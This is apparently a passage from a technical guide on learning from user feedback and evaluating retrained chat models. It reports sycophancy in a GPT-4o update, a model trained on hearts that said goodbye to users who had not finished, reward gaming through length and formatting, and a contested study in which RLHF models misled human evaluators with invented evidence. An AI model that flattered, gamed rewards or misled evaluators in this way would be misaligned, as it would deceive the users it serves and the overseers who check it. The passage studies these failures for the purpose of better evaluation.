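| Corrects the answer or rephrases the request | A bad mark, and sometimes a better answer | The request was unclear or has changed |
| Asks the model to regenerate its answer | A bad mark, or a preference pair if the user continues from the new answer | Curiosity about the alternatives |
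| Keeps talking | A good mark | The answer failed and the user is trying again |
| Chooses between two answers side by side | A preference pair | A quick click to get past the question |

Most of these signals concern a single answer, so the developer can't use the Bradley–Terry formula. The usual substitute is a classifier that predicts the reaction from the conversation and the answer:

loss = −s log σ(u) − (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))

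Here s is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and u is the classifier's score for the answer. Training raises the scores of answers that drew the reaction and lowers the rest.

Corrections appear within ordinary messages, so they must first be found. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read just over 100 conversations with public chatbots and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Very little of it was praise. Labelling the feedback automatically introduces many errors. When they used GPT-4o-mini to find it, the model caught only 36%, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

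### How users differ from paid labellers

Users know what they wanted from an answer, which a paid labeller has to guess. But users choose when to give feedback, and they usually give none. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a heart. Their training set had a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. If none of those were duplicates, collecting them took about 100 million messages. A chatbot that writes 10,000 messages a day would need about 27 years to collect as many. The other 900,000 examples were treated as failures, although many were presumably good answers that nobody marked.

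Users also have no labelling instructions, so one may reward accuracy and another a friendly tone. The developer can't add golden questions or repeated pairs to their conversations to check the quality of their feedback.

Users' interests can also conflict with the developer's rules. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average, because people tend to thank a model for not refusing an improper request. Some users gave praise as part of an attempt to get around the model's safety training. The classifier that Han and colleagues trained on hearts gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering the training data for safety barely helped.

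### BlenderBot 3x and its hostile users

Meta tried early on to retrain an open model on its conversations with the public. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how the conversations that people agreed to share were used to train its successor, BlenderBot 3x. By mid-November the team had about 228,000 conversations and 94,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

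About 30% of participants tried to trick the chatbot or sent it abuse. A conversation counted as hostile if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Crowd workers rated 46% of users' messages in hostile conversations as good, compared with 75% in ordinary ones. A small trial before the launch and the press coverage had drawn far fewer hostile users.

A thumbs up was weak evidence of quality. Crowd workers approved of 90% of the chatbot's messages that users liked and 83% of those with no reaction. Dislikes were more informative, though crowd workers still approved of 53% of the messages users marked as nonsensical.

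To remove unreliable users, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on part of the feedback and used it to predict the rest. If a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions too often, they discarded all of that user's feedback. They then compared reward models trained on different labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy on messages where three crowd workers agreed |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% |
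| Users' thumbs, without unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Crowd workers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowd workers' labels and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

The test favours crowd workers' labels because crowd workers also supplied the correct answers. Still, there were only about 23,000 of those labels, a quarter of the number of users' thumbs ratings, and adding the users' feedback to them raised the score by just 0.4 points.

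In trials with a 3-billion-parameter version, training the chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not significantly improve it. Training a reward model on the ratings and using it to label all the chatbot's past messages worked much better. This raised the share of new answers that the project's main reward model scored as good from 83.3% to 89.5%. Using labels from the main reward model itself, which was also trained on data from crowd workers and safety datasets, raised the share to 90.4%.

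Crowd workers rated 94.4% of the full-size BlenderBot 3x's answers as good after three iterations of training, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. New users gave a thumbs up to 3.5% of its messages, compared with 2.1% for the predecessor, and a thumbs down to slightly fewer. This is good evidence that a developer can improve an open model with public conversations. But the project relied on paid labels to interpret users' ratings, so it doesn't show that those ratings are enough on their own.

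Learning from good and bad marks did not make the smaller chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of its replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues replaced unsafe replies in the training data with a polite change of subject, and trained the chatbot not to change the subject in harmless conversations. This raised the share of safe replies to 99.6%, according to a safety classifier. For the full-size model, they also dropped positive examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages.

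### Five signals in CharacterFlywheel

In Meta's later chat-character project, Nie and colleagues modelled five signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, reacted with a heart, gave a thumbs up, gave a thumbs down, or wrote feedback about the reply. They kept only continuation and thumbs up, which performed most consistently.

In a small study, the classifiers for these two signals largely agreed with the reward model trained on paid labels about which versions were better, and their scores generally rose from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 was the overoptimised release that reduced depth of engagement, so the classifiers may have made the same mistakes as the reward model.

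Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these classifiers unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs up to the final answer. The classifier therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A classifier could predict ratings well by recognising the type of conversation, which is no help in choosing between two replies to the same message.
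- The classifiers gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

The project therefore used the two signals only as extra scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. A biased score can make rejection sampling pick the wrong reply, but it can't keep pushing the model towards more extreme replies, as it can in reinforcement learning.

The team kept paid preference labels as the main reward because user signals were still noisy after heavy filtering, but it could control the quality and mix of the labels it bought. This is sensible, but Nie and colleagues report no A/B test of the same model with and without the two signals, so how much the signals contributed is unknown.

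### What written feedback adds

A complaint such as "you forgot the units" contains more information than a thumbs down, because it shows what to fix. Liu and colleagues tested whether that information helps in training. They collected 20,000 conversations for each version of the experiment, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter open models on them. These are the results for conversations from WildChat, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench's requests are longer.

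| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

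Training on answers that used the complaint worked best on the short questions and badly on the long requests. One likely reason is that a complaint often adds something the original request didn't mention. Training on the improved answer then teaches the model to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when the request is already clear and detailed. Much of the overall improvement came from copying a stronger model, since training on its answers to random requests helped nearly everywhere.

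Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that written feedback is useful and that the usual tests fail to show this. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. A second model made four faulty versions of each answer, each with one error inserted in a different way, for a total of 2,000. It also wrote a short complaint about each, of the kind a user might type. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each faulty answer with and without the complaint. Neither model was retrained.

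| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real users' complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real users' complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the small model on inserted errors, but the gap is about as large.)

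The large model found most of the inserted errors by itself, and giving it the complaint eliminated about two thirds of those it missed. Less specific feedback helped less. Complaints that explained the fix raised the success rate by 9 to 32 points, and complaints that only identified the problem raised it by 6 to 17. Just "wrong", the kind of complaint closest to a thumbs down, raised it by 3 to 10.

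The results on real complaints are weaker evidence. An LLM judge decided whether each revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read that complaint. The judge's verdicts also agreed poorly with a person's (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues had first removed the 52% of complaints that another model classified as personal or subjective, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. The simulated complaints were also always correct, unlike those of real users.

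When an LLM judge simply compared the two revisions of the large model's answers, it preferred the one made without feedback, by 38% to 27% on inserted errors and 55% to 33% on real complaints. A further control showed that the effect of an extra revision can be mistaken for a gain from feedback. The researchers took revisions made without feedback that had left the error in place, and had the large model revise them again with the complaint. The judge preferred these second revisions to the first ones by 51% to 38%. But it preferred second revisions made without the complaint to those made with it, by 57% to 29%.

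The control therefore removed the gain in the judge's preference but not the gain in errors fixed. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback fixed the problem, yet the judge chose it 34% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards polished style, and think judges tend to miss the same errors that models fail to correct without feedback. This explanation fits the inserted errors well, because the correct fix was known.

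The result from Don-Yehiya and colleagues only partly answers the doubts about written feedback as training data. In the earlier experiment, the trained models answered new requests that came with no complaint, so a judge overlooking specific corrections can't be the only cause of their poor WildBench scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but that still has to be tested by retraining a model and scoring it on questions with checkable answers.

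### Finding the careless users

When a chatbot shows two answers side by side, a user may read both or just click one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to tell which users are paying attention. The two answers come from different models, one stronger than the other, and

chance of choosing the stronger model's answer = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often attentive users prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and someone clicking at random 50%. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating where each user falls.

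It takes many comparisons to tell whether one user is choosing carefully. After 50, the margin of error on a user's choices is about 13 points, which is larger than the difference between full and half attention in this example. Careless users are easier to spot when the gap between the models is wider.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained model by 1 to 6 points in all four main tests. In a separate comparison of model pairs, filtering raised the win rate from 58% to 64% when μ was 0.98 and from 60% to 64% when μ was 0.74, but it had no effect when both answers came from the same model.

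The experiment lacks an important baseline, which is to ignore the users and always mark the stronger model's answer as better, as in delta learning. When μ is 0.98, this would match 98% of attentive users' choices. The method is more useful when the models are closer in strength, because users' choices then add information. But it may then mistake unusual taste for carelessness, since someone who reads closely and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive. The study had no real users, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

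### How approval comes to reward flattery

Filtering out careless users doesn't remove all misleading feedback, because attentive users can give it too. People often like being agreed with, and a user with a mistaken belief may sincerely prefer the answer that confirms it. Training on such approval can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or works against the users' interests.

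The feedback data already contain part of this pattern. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs up cluster around flattering endings. In the data on hearts, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A classifier that learns only this fact scores a goodbye about 0.69 higher than an average message, however useful either message was. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that difference would mean the goodbye wins two thirds of comparisons.

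The best-known failure involved a closed model, GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update to it in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

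This was the company's early assessment, and the company gave no results from training the same update without the thumbs reward. User feedback therefore probably contributed, but it has not been proven to be the only cause.

The checks before release failed partly because they also measured approval, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to pass such tests. In A/B tests, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

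Soon afterwards, Han and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly in an open model, Llama 3 70B. They trained it with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on the third, and tested the resulting models on Meta's users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
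|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Both models trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the higher weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had not finished. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

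The same classifier worked much better as a measuring tool. Across ten earlier models not trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to return in the second week. Problems began when the classifier became a training target, which supports the decision in CharacterFlywheel to use user signals only for ranking.

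Neither Meta project reports testing whether its models agreed with users' false beliefs or bad plans, so the evidence on open models covers tone and needless goodbyes better than these more dangerous kinds of sycophancy. In CharacterFlywheel, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could reflect warmth, flattery or both.

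Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores, so that charm can't make up for being unhelpful. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the helpfulness reward model gave flattering answers lower scores, which depends on whether the paid labellers whose ratings trained it had marked flattery down.

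## Testing whether the retrained model is better

The flattering update to GPT-4o passed its release tests partly because they measured what training had rewarded, users' approval. Other tests can fail for a similar reason. In rising order of cost, a developer can:

- score the reward model on a benchmark
- have an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares answers) assess the policy
- ask people to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them
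- run an A/B test on live users

The developer should run its chosen test on the retrained model, the model from before it bought the labels, and a version trained with cheaper labels.

### Reward-model benchmarks

A reward-model benchmark measures how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Running one takes little compute and doesn't require retraining the policy, so developers often use these benchmarks to choose between reward models. RewardBench was the first and became the standard.

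While preparing Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. Scores on the old and new tests rose together overall. But as RewardBench scores climbed from about 80 to over 90, results on the newer tests sometimes improved, sometimes got worse and sometimes stayed the same. A few rows from their results show how loose the connection is:

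| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |

GPT-4o scored six points lower than the older Skywork model on RewardBench but nearly three points higher on the newer tests. The last two models tied on RewardBench but differed by three points on the newer tests.

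Flaws in RewardBench's own items are part of the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that its correct mathematics answers put the result in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore get these items right by recognising the layout. GPT-4 also labelled which answer was correct in some of the harder chat items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

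Newer benchmarks avoid some of these faults. RM-Bench has three versions of each right and wrong answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing the reward model's scores across all nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one shows how much style affects them. In RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to check that the reward model doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

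Even a better benchmark for reward models may be a poor guide to the trained policy's performance. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and trained policies' results in mathematics, coding and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But the calculation used only four reward models, and even the higher correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Like Malik and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy predicted results less well for PPO than for picking the best of several answers.

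A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor predictor of how much it improves the policy, partly because benchmark prompts differ from training prompts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to produce smaller improvements in the policy. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy predicted improvement much better.

Good reward models often have nearly the same accuracy, which makes it hard to tell how well accuracy predicts the results of policies trained with them. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3's labels and policy results, but its reward models all scored between 73% and 76%. A measure that also included the reward models' written reasons predicted policy results better.

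Accuracy on fixed answers also can't show what happens once the policy starts to exploit the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared two policies trained against versions of the same small judge model, one fine-tuned for judging and one without that fine-tuning. The policy trained against the fine-tuned judge peaked much higher, at an Elo score of 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542. Which judge was better therefore depended on when training stopped.

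A developer will probably learn more from a few hundred held-back pairs of its current policy's answers to its own prompts than from a public benchmark. A short training run against each of two or three candidate reward models is better still, because the developer can then test the resulting policies.

### LLM judges and HelpSteer3's policies

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did this with HelpSteer3-Preference. They retrained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three reward models: one trained on the English-language parts of the dataset, one trained on the other-languages part, and an earlier NVIDIA reward model. They used a reinforcement learning method called RLOO, which samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

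They then tested the policies with LLM judges on three benchmarks. Arena Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Earlier experiments also used the other two benchmarks, MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has real users' requests.

| Reward model used in training | Its RM-Bench score | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | WildBench | Average length on Arena Hard |
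|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 62.4 | 8.29 | 52.5 | 3,020 characters |
| Other languages | 82.4 | 69.8 | 8.81 | 55.5 | 2,946 characters |
| English-language | 79.9 | 87.0 | 9.24 | 60.0 | 10,203 characters |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 80.7 | 9.04 | 58.9 | 3,558 characters |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the smallest gain on all three tests. The policy trained with the English-language reward model beat GPT-4o's score of 79.3 on Arena Hard, but its answers were more than three times as long as the original model's.

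The English-language reward model was also far more sensitive to length. When both answers in an RM-Bench pair were short, it picked the right one 84.6% of the time, and the other-languages model did so 84.7% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English-language model's accuracy dropped by 24.8 points to 59.8%, while the other model's dropped by only 6.4 points to 78.3%. Adding formatting to a long wrong answer lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the English-language model and 4.0 points for the other.

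One reading is that the English-language reward model produced a better policy and RM-Bench failed to predict it. Longer answers can contain more of what a user needs. Wang and colleagues argue that skipping an unwanted section on a screen is easier than asking a follow-up question, although they accept that users won't find everything in the answers useful. The earlier NVIDIA model gives this reading some support, because its policy gained 18 points on Arena Hard with answers only 18% longer, and length alone probably doesn't explain a gain that large.

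The other possible explanation is that the LLM judges, like the reward model, favour long, formatted answers. Among the three retrained policies, those that used more formatting scored higher on Arena Hard. The original model's answers averaged 0.6 headings, compared with 1.3 after retraining with the other-languages reward model, 2.5 with the earlier NVIDIA model and 9.0 with the English-language one. Three policies could easily fall into this order by chance, but the pattern shows that the earlier NVIDIA model's result doesn't rule out an effect of style.

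The training runs differed too. The English-language run lasted 430 steps, while the other-languages run lasted only 90, at a higher learning rate. (A first English-language run at the higher rate collapsed after about 140 steps.) Each policy was also trained on its own reward model's prompts, so the other-languages policy was trained on prompts in Chinese, Korean, French and ten other languages, then tested in English on benchmarks such as Arena Hard. The run with the earlier NVIDIA model lasted 100 steps at the same learning rate as the other-languages run, so the amount of training can't explain why it did better. The language of the prompts might.

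A statistical adjustment called style control can help to tell these readings apart. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ × (A's extra length and formatting)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and γ, estimated from many comparisons, measures how much the judge favours length and formatting for their own sake. On Arena Hard, the original model's score corresponds to odds of winning of about 1.7 to 1, and the English-language policy's to about 6.7 to 1. If the policy's extra length and formatting alone multiplied the odds by four, they would account for the whole improvement. The scores in the table are not adjusted for this effect. *RM-Bench* found that policies' scores fell less under style control when their reward models had done better on its hard chat items, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. This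 suggests that the English-language policy's score would fall more than the other-languages policy's.

Style control can also hide real improvements, because good answers to difficult questions often need to be longer. A more decisive test would retrain the policies with the same prompts, learning rate and number of steps. People with real questions in the relevant subjects would then compare each policy's answers with the original model's, without knowing which was which and with enough time to read both. They would judge the answers once as written and once after an editor had cut them all to about 3,000 characters. If the English-language policy won both comparisons, its content would be better. If it won only at full length, people would be valuing the extra material. If people saw no improvement where the LLM judge's scores showed a large one, the judge was probably rewarding style.

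As an easier first check, the developer can ask the original model for long answers with many headings and score those on Arena Hard. If the score rises into the 80s without any retraining, the developer can't use the benchmark to show that retraining improved the model.

### Training on a leaderboard's data

A policy can also score higher on an LLM-judged benchmark because its training data resemble the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model on three data mixtures. All three runs had the same number of steps and differed only in how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to the Arena Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

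| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena Hard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU fell slightly. This can happen even if no test question appears in the training data. Chatbot Arena visitors tend to ask certain kinds of question, such as puzzles and programming problems, and a model trained on them learns which kinds of answer win. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Prompts also recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-copies.

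LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain in live human votes. This is a fair objection to claims about the leaderboard, but the problem shown in the experiment still affects developers who rely on Arena Hard.

MMLU is also a weak test of whether the gains were general. It consists of multiple-choice questions about facts, and practice at chatting probably wouldn't raise the score much, even if it made the model better at other kinds of conversation. Chat prompts from a different source, such as the developer's own customers, would have been a better test. A developer who trains on public chat data should keep a set of such prompts for testing and never train on them.

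Testing many versions and reporting only the best one causes a related problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of a model submitted to Chatbot Arena scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, and chance can indeed explain the gap. But a developer who publishes only the higher score makes a chance difference look like an improvement. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 20 identical models would score, on average, about 20 points above their true level.

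LMArena estimates a much smaller effect on its own leaderboard, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect fades as new votes arrive. A developer choosing between 20 versions of a policy should also use new votes, picking the winner on one set of comparisons and measuring the improvement on another.

### Blind comparisons by people

People can judge whether an extra section is useful or only adds length, so their comparisons are a check on both reward models and LLM judges. How the test is run also matters, especially in conversations with several turns. Nie and colleagues showed people replies from the old and new chat-character models at every turn, then continued the conversation with one of the two replies, chosen at random. If they had always continued with the preferred reply, the model that wrote it would have had an advantage in later turns because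 the conversation history would have been in its own style.

Small improvements need many comparisons. If the new model's true win rate is p, the number needed is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between two equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a true win rate of 52%, the top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.42)², or 1.96, and the bottom is 0.02², or 0.0004, which gives about 4,900 comparisons. With that many, two equally good models would produce an observed win rate between 48.6% and 51.4% in 95% of tests, and a model that truly wins 52% of the time would usually score above that range.

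| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 50.2% | 490,000 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

In human comparisons, successive versions of Meta's chat-character model had win rates of 50.2% to 52.5% over the previous version. A developer should expect improvements of this size from one round of retraining, and few developers could detect the smallest of them. With 1,000 comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 52% has only a 24% chance of showing a statistically significant lead, and a 10% chance of appearing to lose.

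Collecting 4,900 comparisons would cost $2,450 at $0.50 each. Comparing long answers costs more. If each pair took seven minutes, as in the experiment with highlighted passages, the work would take about 570 hours and cost about $8,600 at $15 an hour.

The formula also assumes that every comparison has a winner and that the comparisons are independent. If 31.5% of comparisons are ties, as in Meta's test of Llama 2 against ChatGPT, a developer needs about 7,200 comparisons to get 4,900 with a winner. Asking ten people about the same prompt gives less information than asking each of them about a different one. Noisy labels further increase the number of comparisons needed.

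Testing the newest model against a much older one takes fewer comparisons than testing it against the previous version. If four successive versions each beat the last 52% of the time, and preferences are consistent, the fourth should beat the starting model about 58% of the time, which about 310 comparisons are enough to detect. The result won't show which round helped, but it does show whether the whole series was worth the money. Meta's comparisons with a fixed rival, GPT-4o, had the same advantage, because the total gain over several versions is much easier to distinguish from chance than the gain from any one version.

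### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

A large, blind test can still give the wrong result if people can't tell whether an answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's answers harder to judge. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

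They trained 7-billion-parameter open models with PPO. For the stories, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. Each evaluator had three minutes to judge an answer about a story or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether the model wrote it before or after training. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

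| Task and reward | Rise in answers that people accepted | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so a developer who measured only approval would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved. With the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

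The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it misled people much less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that faults in the training set-up had probably inflated these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software cut each story to fit a prompt of 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance to learn the right answer, and the reward models could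 score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer Llama model that wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had found almost no change. Chandna and colleagues then kept the newer model and the written reasoning, but went back to shortened stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. That result seems fragile, because it may also have depended on the older model or the lack of written reasoning.

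They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and nobody has rerun it with full prompts. In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend their set-up, saying that many companies cut long inputs to save computing and that hiding the stories from the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

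The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the human results still matter to a developer choosing a test, because they show that human evaluators could miss serious faults in a training run. In this case, the faulty run made the model no more accurate, yet the people who checked its answers approved more of them.

As an easy safeguard, the developer can include questions with known answers and count how often evaluators accept wrong answers from the old and new models. If the rate rises from 41% to 65%, as it did in the first setting, about 70 wrong answers from each model give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. More time and access to sources should also help evaluators, though Wen and colleagues didn't test either.

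### Live A/B tests

An A/B test measures how people behave when they use the model for their own purposes. It can reveal failures that earlier tests missed, as it did with version 12 of Meta's chat-character model, which the reward model had strongly preferred.

The drawback is that the test needs many users. Suppose the average user is active in 20% of the periods that the test counts, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20.4%, a relative gain of 2%, a developer needs about 88,000 users in each group. Detecting a gain of 8.8%, the largest that Nie and colleagues report for this measure, would take about 4,600 in each. Even Meta's first three tests, run on a small scale before the launch, were too small to show whether every version had helped. Some of the margins of error included zero, and the team relied on the results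 all being in the same direction.

Live tests also measure only what users do. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain or leave, and users may spend more time with a sycophantic model. The developer still needs to test the model on questions with known answers and test separately for harmful behaviour, and should do both before thousands of people use the new model.

Many developers of open-weight models can't run an A/B test because people download the model and use it on their own machines. Their last test before release is usually a blind comparison by people. They can make it more realistic by asking a few organisations that use the model to supply recent prompts and have the people who wrote them judge the answers.
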